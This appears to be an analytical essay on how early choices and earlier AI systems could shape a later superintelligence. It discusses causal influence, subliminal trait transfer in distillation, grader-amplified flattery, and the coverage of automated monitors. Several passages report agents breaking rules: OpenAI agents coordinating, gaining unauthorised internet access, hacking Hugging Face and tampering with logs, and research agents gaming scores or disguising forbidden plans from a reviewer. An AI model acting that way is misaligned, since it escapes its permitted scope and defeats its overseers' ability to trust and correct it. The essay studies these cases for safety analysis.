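The two of them therefore agreed on a bleaker view than the word "shaping" suggests. The essayist still had some hope that people with enough skill and luck could get AI they controlled, use it to hold off rivals, and then take more time over alignment. That would require much more than the kind of influence a stone has on the path of a boulder that hits it. A surveyor who knew the slope might place a stone where it would send the boulder away from a village, but a stone that happens to be lying there may send it anywhere.

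People use "shaping" for at least four things:

- **Any effect:** the later system would have been different in some way.
- **A predictable effect:** someone could have said beforehand what the difference would be.
- **Fine-grained influence:** many different early choices would have led to many different outcomes.
- **Steering:** someone predicts the effects of the available choices and uses them to bring about a chosen outcome.

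### Any effect at all

The philosopher James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats causes as means of changing their effects, so X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The qualification "in the right way" is needed because two things can change together without one causing the other. A barometer's reading drops before a storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle would not bring on a storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention, a "surgical" change to X that can affect Y only through X.

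Suppose a company publishes a set of principles for its AI systems, and the systems behave well. Careful staff may be responsible for both the principles and the good behavior. To find out whether the principles influence the systems, someone would have to change the principles while keeping the staff, the data and everything else the same. If the systems behaved as before, the original principles were a sign of good behavior but not a cause of it.

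Even a deliberate swap of principles can mislead. Woodward gives the example of a useless drug that helps patients through a placebo effect. Similarly, staff who know that the principles have changed might watch the systems more closely, and this extra attention, rather than the new principles, might improve behaviour. A clean test would hide the change from the staff.

An intervention doesn't have to be a human act. The moon causes tides even though nobody can move it. Similarly, a software bug, a chip shortage or a tendency of an earlier AI system can influence a later system without anyone deciding that it should.

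Almost anything has effects in this sense. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000), the philosopher David Lewis considers a man who is poisoned after a large dinner. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the dinner affects exactly when he dies. The gravity of a distant planet also makes a minute difference to the path of a thrown rock. Lewis thinks people may usually neglect differences this small, just as they call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. If such differences count, anyone whose forum post ends up in a training set has influenced superintelligence. People will almost certainly have some effect on it in this sense, but that isn't a very interesting claim.

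### Effects that someone can predict

An effect is more useful if it is reliable. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Suppose adding examples of honest conduct to the training data makes today's models more honest in 90 experiments out of 100. A developer can then predict the result of the 101st. But the relationship might break down in systems that can tell when someone is testing them, and the prediction would then be wrong for the systems that matter most.

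Woodward also discusses proportionality, which means describing a cause at the right level of detail. "The company trained it well" is too broad if only one part of the training produced the result. A complete record of the training run is too detailed, because most of what it contains made no difference. A rival that wants the same result needs to know which part of the training to copy.

Some actions have predictable effects but give little choice over the outcome. Cutting the power to a data centre will stop a training run, and restoring it will let the run continue, but neither action selects the goals of the resulting system. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses the same contrast in biology, where the presence of one protein can set off the growth of an entire body part. Biologists call such a protein permissive, because it allows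 a complex process to go ahead, and distinguish it from instructive causes. Money for a training run is mostly permissive in this sense, because the system can't be built without it but an extra 10% does not make the system honest.

### Measuring fine-grained influence

A permissive cause lacks influence in Lewis's sense. As Noordhof restates Lewis's account in *In defence of influence?*, an event C influences an event E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would have led to a range of versions of E, at least some of them different from one another. Turning a radio's volume knob influences how loud the radio is in this sense, but plugging it in mostly does not.

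Jonathan Schaffer objected that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and Noordhof thinks important parts of Schaffer's argument are defective. Their dispute is about which events count as causes. It matters less for working out how much a superintelligence's character would vary with the choices made before it.

Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turn this idea into a number by using information theory. Their measure is the information that a cause, when set by intervention, carries about its effect:

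I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

where

- Ĉ is the early choice. The hat means that an intervention set it, so nothing else influenced both the choice and the outcome.
- E is the outcome.
- H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the choice, measured in bits. It is −Σ p log₂ p, added up over the possible outcomes. One fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.
- H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once the choice is known.

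Suppose a developer is equally likely to train an early system in any of four ways, A, B, C or D. Four kinds of superintelligence might follow.

| What the four choices lead to | H(E) | H(E given the choice) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a different outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| A and B lead to one outcome, C and D to another | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each leads to its own outcome 70% of the time, and to each of the other three 10% of the time | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
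| All lead to the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A choice that gets its own outcome 70% of the time carries only about a third of the information that a perfectly reliable choice would, as the 70% row shows.

The answer also depends on how likely each choice is. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Suppose each training method still leads to its own outcome, but competition leads the developer to pick the cheapest method 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. Specificity falls from 2 bits to 0.24. The first figure describes what the developer could do, and the second describes how much the outcome varies given what the developer is likely to do. Two people could agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about how much influence the developer has if only one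 of them takes its incentives into account.

Another limitation is that bits measure the number of distinguishable outcomes, not their value. A choice between a superintelligence that kills everyone and one that doesn't carries at most one bit, but someone who wanted only to survive would value it more than a choice among 1,024 equally likely tones of voice, which could carry ten.

Researchers in biology have used the measure in a dispute about how much credit genes deserve for development. Griffiths and colleagues applied it to a simple model of how cells produce mRNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions, and compared coding DNA with other factors. They also identified important difficulties in singling out genes as the most specific causes in development. Weber (2017) argues in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these difficulties can be overcome. AI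 developers could have a similar dispute about whether the data, the staff or the previous model did most to shape a new system. Nobody has the figures to settle it for a superintelligence, so for now the measure is mainly useful for stating the question clearly.

### Influence that nobody can use

Now suppose that each of the four training methods leads to a different kind of superintelligence, but nobody knows which method leads to which kind. The developer has the full 2 bits of influence, but its chance of getting the outcome it wants is one in four, the same as if the outcome were picked at random.

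If the developer can try a method on a small copy and reliably see which outcome it would produce, the test improves those odds without changing the developer's influence.

- With one test, there is a 25% chance that the tested method is the right one. Otherwise the developer guesses among the remaining three. The overall chance of success is 50%.
- With two tests, it is 75%.
- With three tests, it is 100%, because the developer can work out the last method by elimination.

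The specificity stays at 2 bits while the developer's ability to steer goes from none to complete. Much here depends on the assumption that small tests show what the full system will do. Each test also takes time, and a short interval may not leave enough.

Conversely, if all four methods lead to the same outcome and everybody knows it, the developer can predict the outcome but cannot change it by choosing among them. Steering requires that the methods lead to different outcomes, and that somebody both knows which method leads to which outcome and is able to choose between them. An outside researcher with an excellent theory may not be able to make that choice.

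For this reason, the four kinds of shaping do not quite form a strict order. The developer with four unlabelled methods has fine-grained influence but can't predict its effect. An engineer who can only approve or cancel a training run lacks fine-grained influence, but can still steer if the situation calls for cancelling.

An AI system might also steer its successor very well, if it understood how the successor's training worked and wanted it to share its goals. The people at the company would still have affected the successor, since they built the AI and gave it the job, but they would not have steered it.

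### Someone else would have built it

A person may have no influence over whether something happens if a backup would have caused it anyway. In Lewis's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on her. Lewis replies that when and how it breaks still depend on her. He points out that if the authorities hadn't hanged the bushranger Ned Kelly, he would still have died eventually, but it would have been a different death.

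Developers often excuse their work by saying that someone else would build the system anyway. *A path to human autonomy* opens with a quotation saying that a law against thinking machines just leaves them to whoever ignores it. The essay also argues that a pause on large training runs would send the same researchers to look for better algorithms. It estimates that a government takeover of the leading laboratories could delay superintelligence by two years, or perhaps three. Such a takeover would affect when superintelligence arrives but have very little effect on whether it does.

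How much a developer shapes a later system depends partly on what its rivals would have built instead. If one developer builds superintelligence in March and a rival would have built an identical system in June, the first developer's decision to go ahead moves the date by three months and changes nothing else. But rivals are seldom identical, and the excuse that someone else would have built it anyway is stronger for a system's capability than for its goals or who controls it. Every competitor wants a more capable system, but they may want it to do quite different things, and they certainly disagree about who should be in charge of it. Competition could narrow those differences too, if safer designs cost more, so how similar the rival's system would be has to be argued case by case.

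Partial backups reduce influence by a measurable amount. Suppose the earlier developer, whose four methods each lead to a different outcome, has a rival with a 40% chance of getting there first. The rival's superintelligence is equally likely to be any of the four kinds, whatever the developer does. The developer then gets the outcome its method leads to 70% of the time: 60% from finishing first, and 10% from the rival happening to produce the same thing. This reduces its influence over the result to 0.64 bits, as shown in the table, which is about two-thirds less than it would have without the rival, even though it is still more likely than not to win the race.

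Another weakness of the excuse is that it holds for each person but not for the group. Suzy can say that the bottle would have broken without her throw, and Billy can say the same, but it would have survived if neither had thrown. Ten developers might each truthfully say that their own restraint would change nothing, even though the ten together determine the outcome. If they agreed to hold back, none of them could still say that another of the ten would have gone ahead anyway.

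### The last training process decides

Early choices can also lose their influence because a later stage overrides them. Lewis discusses soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher rank, so they advance because of the major. The sergeant's order reaches them too, but it doesn't affect what they do.

We can tell whether an early AI system shaped a later one by asking whether the later system would have been different if the early one had recommended something else. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If the sergeant had shouted "Retreat!" instead, the soldiers would still have advanced, but if the major had, they would have retreated, so only the major's order made a difference. Now suppose an early AI system recommends that its successors be honest, and the eventual superintelligence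 is honest. If the company's final training rewards honesty and would have produced it whatever the early system recommended, the recommendation made no more difference than the sergeant's order. Agreement between the two systems is therefore weak evidence that the early one shaped the later one.

Statisticians have a related idea called screening off. The final training process screens off an early choice from the outcome if, once you know everything about that process, learning the early choice doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. The early choice can still have influenced the outcome by helping to determine the final process. If the early system wrote the data or set the tests for the final training, it influenced the outcome through that training.

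So early choices have no influence only if the final process determines the outcome and is itself unaffected by what happened earlier. In intermediate cases, the final process limits how much those choices can affect the outcome. If it can end in only two ways, an early choice among four methods can transmit at most one bit of information to the outcome, even if each method produced a very different early system.

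People who work on an early system might give it exactly the character they intended, only for a training run two years later to erase that character. Someone who was less interested in the early system but helped shape the last training process would then have had more influence over the result.

### The same curve can lead to different outcomes

Events during a takeoff can shape the superintelligence even if the takeoff is quick and smooth. Smoothness describes only the curve of capability over time, which doesn't show the systems' goals, who controls the systems, or how widely people share the benefits.

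The capability index described earlier, which rises smoothly from human level to superintelligence in ten months, could look the same in two different histories. In one, the developer trains every system to accept correction from people and ends up with a superintelligence that people can redirect. In the other, the developer rewards only results and ends up with a superintelligence that resists redirection. The graphs would be identical if the two methods cost the same and produced the same scores every month. In practice the scores may differ, because training a system to accept correction could reduce its capability. But one such pair of histories is enough to show that a smooth curve doesn't rule out shaping later systems.

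Although a smooth takeoff is compatible with shaping a later AI system, smoothness may still affect the odds of doing so. It makes the effects of a developer's choices easier to predict, because what developers learn from one system is more likely to apply to the next. But Christiano's argument for smoothness relies on competition between well-funded developers, which also means that if one didn't make an advance, many others could. If he is right, no single developer has much influence over whether or when an advance happens.

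A sudden jump by one project would reverse both effects. Nobody else could produce the same result in time, so that project's choices might determine the outcome very precisely, but its members might have no idea what those choices would do.

In another forum discussion, two participants disagreed about which kind of takeoff would be easier to steer. One argued that if a single system quickly came to dominate, the goals of the initial AI would matter enormously, whereas many generations of AI spreading through the economy would be much harder to alter predictably. The other replied that the single system might appear with little warning and with more or less random goals, so people would have to do all the work beforehand. A more gradual takeoff, on this view, might include moments when two ways of building AI were equally useful in the short run but one was far better in the long run. For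 example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants developers to replace the standard approach of giving machines a fixed objective. If he is right, a few researchers could improve nearly all later systems by getting the field to switch at such a moment. The reply is fairly persuasive, but it depends on someone recognising the moment before it passes.

The two commenters in the original LessWrong exchange also disagreed less about smoothness than about how many superintelligences would emerge. Quila claimed not to know what takeoff would look like, and quila's view was compatible with a smooth one. The essayist thought several superintelligences might arise and compete, perhaps growing out of a community of weaker AI systems that had partly merged. Quila expected only one, reasoning that a second would have to appear before the first could affect the other side of the planet. Even if several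 did appear together, quila expected them to strike a bargain over their goals, with much the same result as if there were one.

If every route ends with one supremely capable agent, early choices can't affect how many agents there are in the end or how capable they become. But quila's argument leaves open what goals that agent would have. A bargain among several agents would also presumably reflect what each of them wanted, and how strong each was, when they made it. Early choices could therefore matter a great deal even on quila's view, unless the process also leads agents towards the same goals.

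### Calendar time and the number of decisions

People tend to confuse the length of an interval with the number of points in it at which events could go differently. The essayist's remark about a period short by the clock but large in its effects also helps distinguish the two. A developer that makes one important decision a week for ten months makes about 43, more than twice the 20 it would make in ten years at two a year.

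Making more decisions does not necessarily give a developer more control over the outcome. With the weekly decisions, a developer has seven days to learn what the previous one did, compared with six months for the half-yearly ones. A developer that makes each decision before it understands the effects of the last may greatly affect the outcome without having much control over what it is.

An AI workforce can also make fewer independent decisions than it seems to. Suppose copies of one model do the work of millions of researchers, and each copy has to choose between a quick method and a careful one. If the copies all reason the same way, they will tend to make the same choice, so their millions of decisions will amount to roughly one. The people who trained the model may have determined that choice months earlier without noticing.

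A count of the decisions that shape the next AI system should separate those made by people from those made by AI systems. If AI systems take over a growing share of the research, the total may rise while the number that people make falls. Suppose people and AI systems each make 100 such decisions a month at the start of the interval, and ten months later people make 20 a month and AI systems make 10,000. People would then be making about 0.2% of the decisions. They could still have most of the control over the next system if their 20 decisions set the terms for the other 10,000, for instance by determining which AI systems may take part in training it. But if the 20 are mostly approvals of plans that nobody has time to read, either the AI systems are in control or nobody is.

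## How earlier AI systems and people change the next ones

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on one internal platform at Anthropic. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use a computer and work through a task in many steps. Thousands of these agents may have been copies of the same model, so they probably brought far fewer than 30,000 points of view to building the next Claude.

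Several versions of a model also exist side by side. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that models of this kind caused the acceleration METR measured. Customers may therefore be using one version while researchers use a better one to help build a third. OpenAI, Google and other rivals have their own AI populations. The companies affect one another by reading each other's research, hiring each other's staff and hearing about each other's accidents.

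People still decide how much to spend, which big experiments to run and when to release a model. Both people and earlier AI systems can change later systems, but the evidence is much better for some of the ways they do this than for others.

### One mind or many

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. Good imagined one machine designing the next, but they compare the explosion's growth to that of a city and call the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, and language let each generation build on the last.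 The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though a scribe who kept them did not understand what they did for the wider economy.

Evans and his co-workers draw their AI evidence from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Before answering, these models write out something like a debate, with questions and corrections from several viewpoints. The researchers amplified this pattern and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only accuracy also increased the pattern.

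This is decent evidence that debate helps reasoning, but little evidence about how many powerful agents there will be. All the viewpoints in such a debate come from one model, which one company trained and can replace. A company could run a million copies that argue with each other and still dominate everybody else. A future with many powerful agents also requires several organisations to keep pace with one another and their systems to differ in important ways.

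If one system dominates, most of the influence on later systems passes from each of its versions to the next. In a plural population, a later system also depends on what rivals publish, whose outputs end up in its training data, and the rules for dealings between agents. Evans and colleagues put most of their hope in the rules. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want similar roles for AI agents, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm. These rules could outlast any particular agent, so people who write them early might influence systems that don't exist yet. But courts also rely on judges who are roughly as clever as the lawyers, and it is unclear how well the roles would work if one side's agents were far more capable than the other's.

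### Training on an earlier model's outputs

An earlier model can affect a later one most directly by producing its training data. Developers often use models this way on purpose. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" and picks up habits visible in those outputs. More surprisingly, it may also pick up traits that nobody can see in them.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found such an effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with several changes:

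1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes answers that its favorite animal is the cat, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's commercial service. The effect was much less consistent in models with public weights, where it appeared for only a few animals.

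Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation. For each list of numbers r, they calculate

G(r) = log P(r | biased instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

where P is the probability that the model would write that list. A positive G means that the list is slightly more likely from a model that loves cats. Suppose a typical list is only 1% more likely. Nobody could tell anything from one list, but 10,000 such lists together are about e^99 times more likely from the cat-lover than from a neutral model. Someone who reads the data for suspicious content will therefore find nothing, while training can add up the tiny differences.

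The experiments fit this account. At the start of training, G barely predicted how far a single list would push the student towards the trait (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps of training on lists grouped by G, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85.

The same procedure can pass on traits more harmful than a preference for an animal. When the teacher was instructed to be malicious, 29.55% of the student's answers were malicious. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the student too far in the trait's direction during training, which cut the figure to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the numbers task. The defence needs a measure of the unwanted trait, so it helps most against faults that developers already know to look for.

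Nief and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the effect matters much for successors. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what it is. The following results are for wolves and Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

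| System prompt during training | System prompt during the test | Highest share of answers naming the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | the same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | none | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | the same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |

A trait is unlikely to be passed on lastingly if it almost vanishes when one sentence changes. But Nief and colleagues could study only models with public weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models, so the strongest results in the original experiment may have a different explanation. Liu and colleagues also used LoRA, so their work does not show whether full training removes the effect.

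Liu and colleagues found that hidden traits transferred much more weakly when teacher and student were different models. A company's next version may differ a good deal from its last, and a rival's model will usually differ more. If this finding holds at larger scales, hidden traits should pass more easily between closely related models than between models from different companies. Developers who train on a very different model's outputs would still pass on its visible habits, which don't depend on a hidden signal.

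### Marking a successor's work

Earlier models also judge the answers that later ones give. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers fits the principles better, over many pairs. Developers use these choices to train a scoring program, and reward the new model for answers that score well.

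The new model therefore learns from the principles, which people wrote, and also from the grader's reading of them, which may differ from what those people meant. Even a slight difference can grow during training. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and the grader picks the flattering one 55% of the time. A common scoring method sets the difference in score to the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then raises the model's scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has weight κ (kappa), the ideal result of this training is

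new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(0.20/κ)

If the model initially flatters half the time, the old odds are 1. With κ at 0.1, the new odds are about 7.4, so the model flatters in 88% of these cases. With κ at 0.05, it flatters in 98%. A grader's lean of five percentage points is therefore enough to make the model flatter most of the time. A slight preference for honesty would be amplified in the same way, so a good grader could improve its successor by more than its own judgements suggest.

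Real training stops short of the ideal result, and developers can check samples by hand. To measure the grader's influence, they could train two models with the same principles but different graders and compare them. Otherwise, it is hard to tell how much of a model's behavior comes from the written principles and how much from the earlier model that applied them.

### Code and research

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines of code, which it admits measures quantity rather than quality.

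The figure is also a weaker measure of influence than it appears. If an engineer asks for a function and Claude writes roughly what the engineer would have written, Claude changes when the code is finished but has little effect on what the next model is like. Claude has more influence when it chooses between designs that would lead to different models, and such a choice may involve only a few hundred lines out of a million.

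Claude also checks code before it is merged. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website, bugs that some of the best engineers in the field had missed. But if one copy of Claude writes the code and another reviews it, the reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that the writer tends to make.

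Anthropic tries to measure the rest of its research with an R&D Automation Index. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, whose upper levels, as Raj and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe them, are

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of the work under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises.
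- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use, with nobody involved.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5 in any area. "Leads" is somewhat too strong a word for AL4, because a person still sets the task and supervises it.

Anthropic compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's staff is broadly consistent with the index. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

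The most important contributions probably include choosing what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the two choices. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison with people is unfair because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly and had one Claude judge another. The comparison between the models is more informative, and it suggests that Claude is getting better at the part of research that people still do.

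Machines now do most of the checking as well. An automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion or so decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person, so the outcome depends heavily on how the automated systems choose them. Staff presumably read many other transcripts for other work, but through this channel they see at most one in a million.

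### AI systems that do safety research

If AI systems help to build their successors, they could also help to make them safer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring method.

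A larger study went further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults:

- caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- lying under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
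- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, wrote the method up, ran it for about 30 minutes and saw the score. Each agent could also read what the other four had tried. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a rise from 60% to 80%, with a maximum of 100%, scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of several such scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they could not ignore one test to do well on the others. A method also failed if it significantly lowered the model's general ability.

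The best methods worked on all ten faults. They also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they held up in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people got one attempt and never saw a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Scores are noisy, so picking the highest of that many makes any method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. The results support only the conclusion that agents can produce and test far more ideas than people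 can, at about $4 an hour compared with $150.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, but they may still have depended on people, because all of them had read the research literature, which people mostly wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed that reading from one run, the agents lost nearly nine percentage points of improvement, though a single run proves little. The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. Of their hundreds of attempts to correct the fault of caving in to users, 98% used the same basic approach, which came from a paper human researchers had already published.

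One experiment tested almost directly whether an earlier AI system can shape its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The weaker system thus steered the stronger one in a direction that people had chosen.

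The result has limits. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Claude Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that supplied the final score. That audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether heavy training on other tasks would undo the gains.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those attempts. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. These agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is little evidence about agents that would. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, a misaligned system could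 corrupt the development of its successors.

### What people learn from a failure

An earlier system can also change later ones when people notice its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 internal agents, each meant to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

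The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made several changes over the next two months, but some are more likely than others to have resulted from the incident.

OpenAI's pause in training is the best candidate for a case of earlier models changing later ones. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI, in its September account of its research, said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. This shows that the hacking affected when later models arrived, but not that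 it affected what they were like. If OpenAI simply resumed the same training, it would get the same model two weeks later. The model would differ only if staff had used the pause to change the training or the safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that they changed the safeguards. The title of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links new rules to the incident. Earlier in August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. But OpenAI announced the pause alongside a warning that Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking, and a company might tighten its controls for such a model even without the July incident. The incident and the model's ability probably both contributed, but OpenAI's public statements don't show how much each did.

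The link to decisions about releases is weaker still. When OpenAI began to release Astra in September, it limited access, and the public version refused advanced requests for help with hacking. The model's risk level is enough to explain both measures, with or without the incident. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those results were reason enough to hold the model back, although the agents in July had also gone beyond their scope. If an earlier incident did play a part, it could have been the one on 20 September, much closer to the decision, when another agent got round OpenAI's internet restrictions.

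Showing that the July incident mattered would require evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal records might provide it if they showed that staff added the test because of Hugging Face, or that managers had accepted similar results before July. Without such evidence, the shelving shows only that OpenAI acted on a failed test.

Lessons from a failure can spread to companies that had no part in it, but only if somebody detects the failure and makes it public. The Indian Express describes the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown as a response to the year's hacking incidents. Incidents can therefore affect systems at other companies even if the models have no technical connection, whereas hidden traits in training data apparently spread much less easily between such models.

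### Who directs the work

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who plans the work. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball thinks this has never happened. He argues that even people have not done it, because each generation inherits more knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

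Ball regards METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no sign of the strong kind. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that human researchers very often wrote the specifications, working towards goals set by managers. He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to run their agents. On this reading, people chose to buy more of an input, which happens to be AI.

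Ball accepts that even weak recursion could raise capabilities faster than ever before over the next year or so, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. He wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety work now depends on such use. The automated researchers' work supports this point, since a ban would presumably have stopped it too.

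Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for what Ball calls the strong kind, and says it has not reached that point. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company as saying that if it did, "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". The definition used here includes both kinds, because it covers AI research with or without people in the loop.

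The distinction is useful but hard to apply in the middle of the automation scale. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to make a training run cheaper. The agent finds fifty ways to save about the same amount, some of which would make the finished model slightly less honest. It picks one, and the researcher checks the cost and approves it. By Ball's test this is weak recursion, because a person set the task. The researcher did direct the cost, but the agent's choice determined how honest the model would be, and quite possibly neither of them had thought about honesty.

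People can therefore direct one feature of a successor and leave another to the AI, or to chance. They will probably have the most control over whatever they measure, and companies measure cost and capability closely. Researchers could already measure the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study. A fault without a test could go undetected even if a person approved every step of the process.

Once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, Anthropic expects them to stop writing code and only review it. If they review code more slowly than Claude writes it, review will hold up the whole process. A company in a race could remove the delay by reviewing less, which would move it from weak towards strong recursion without any improvement in its AI.

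## Whether early influence lasts over many generations

An AI system may shape its immediate successor but have no effect on the eventual superintelligence, because each later round of training can erase what the previous system passed on. But early traits can also last if each system copies them faithfully or if something makes them hard to change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system has a 90% chance of inheriting a trait, such as candour about its mistakes, from the one before. Otherwise, the training process sets the trait afresh, and its bias produces candour 20% of the time.

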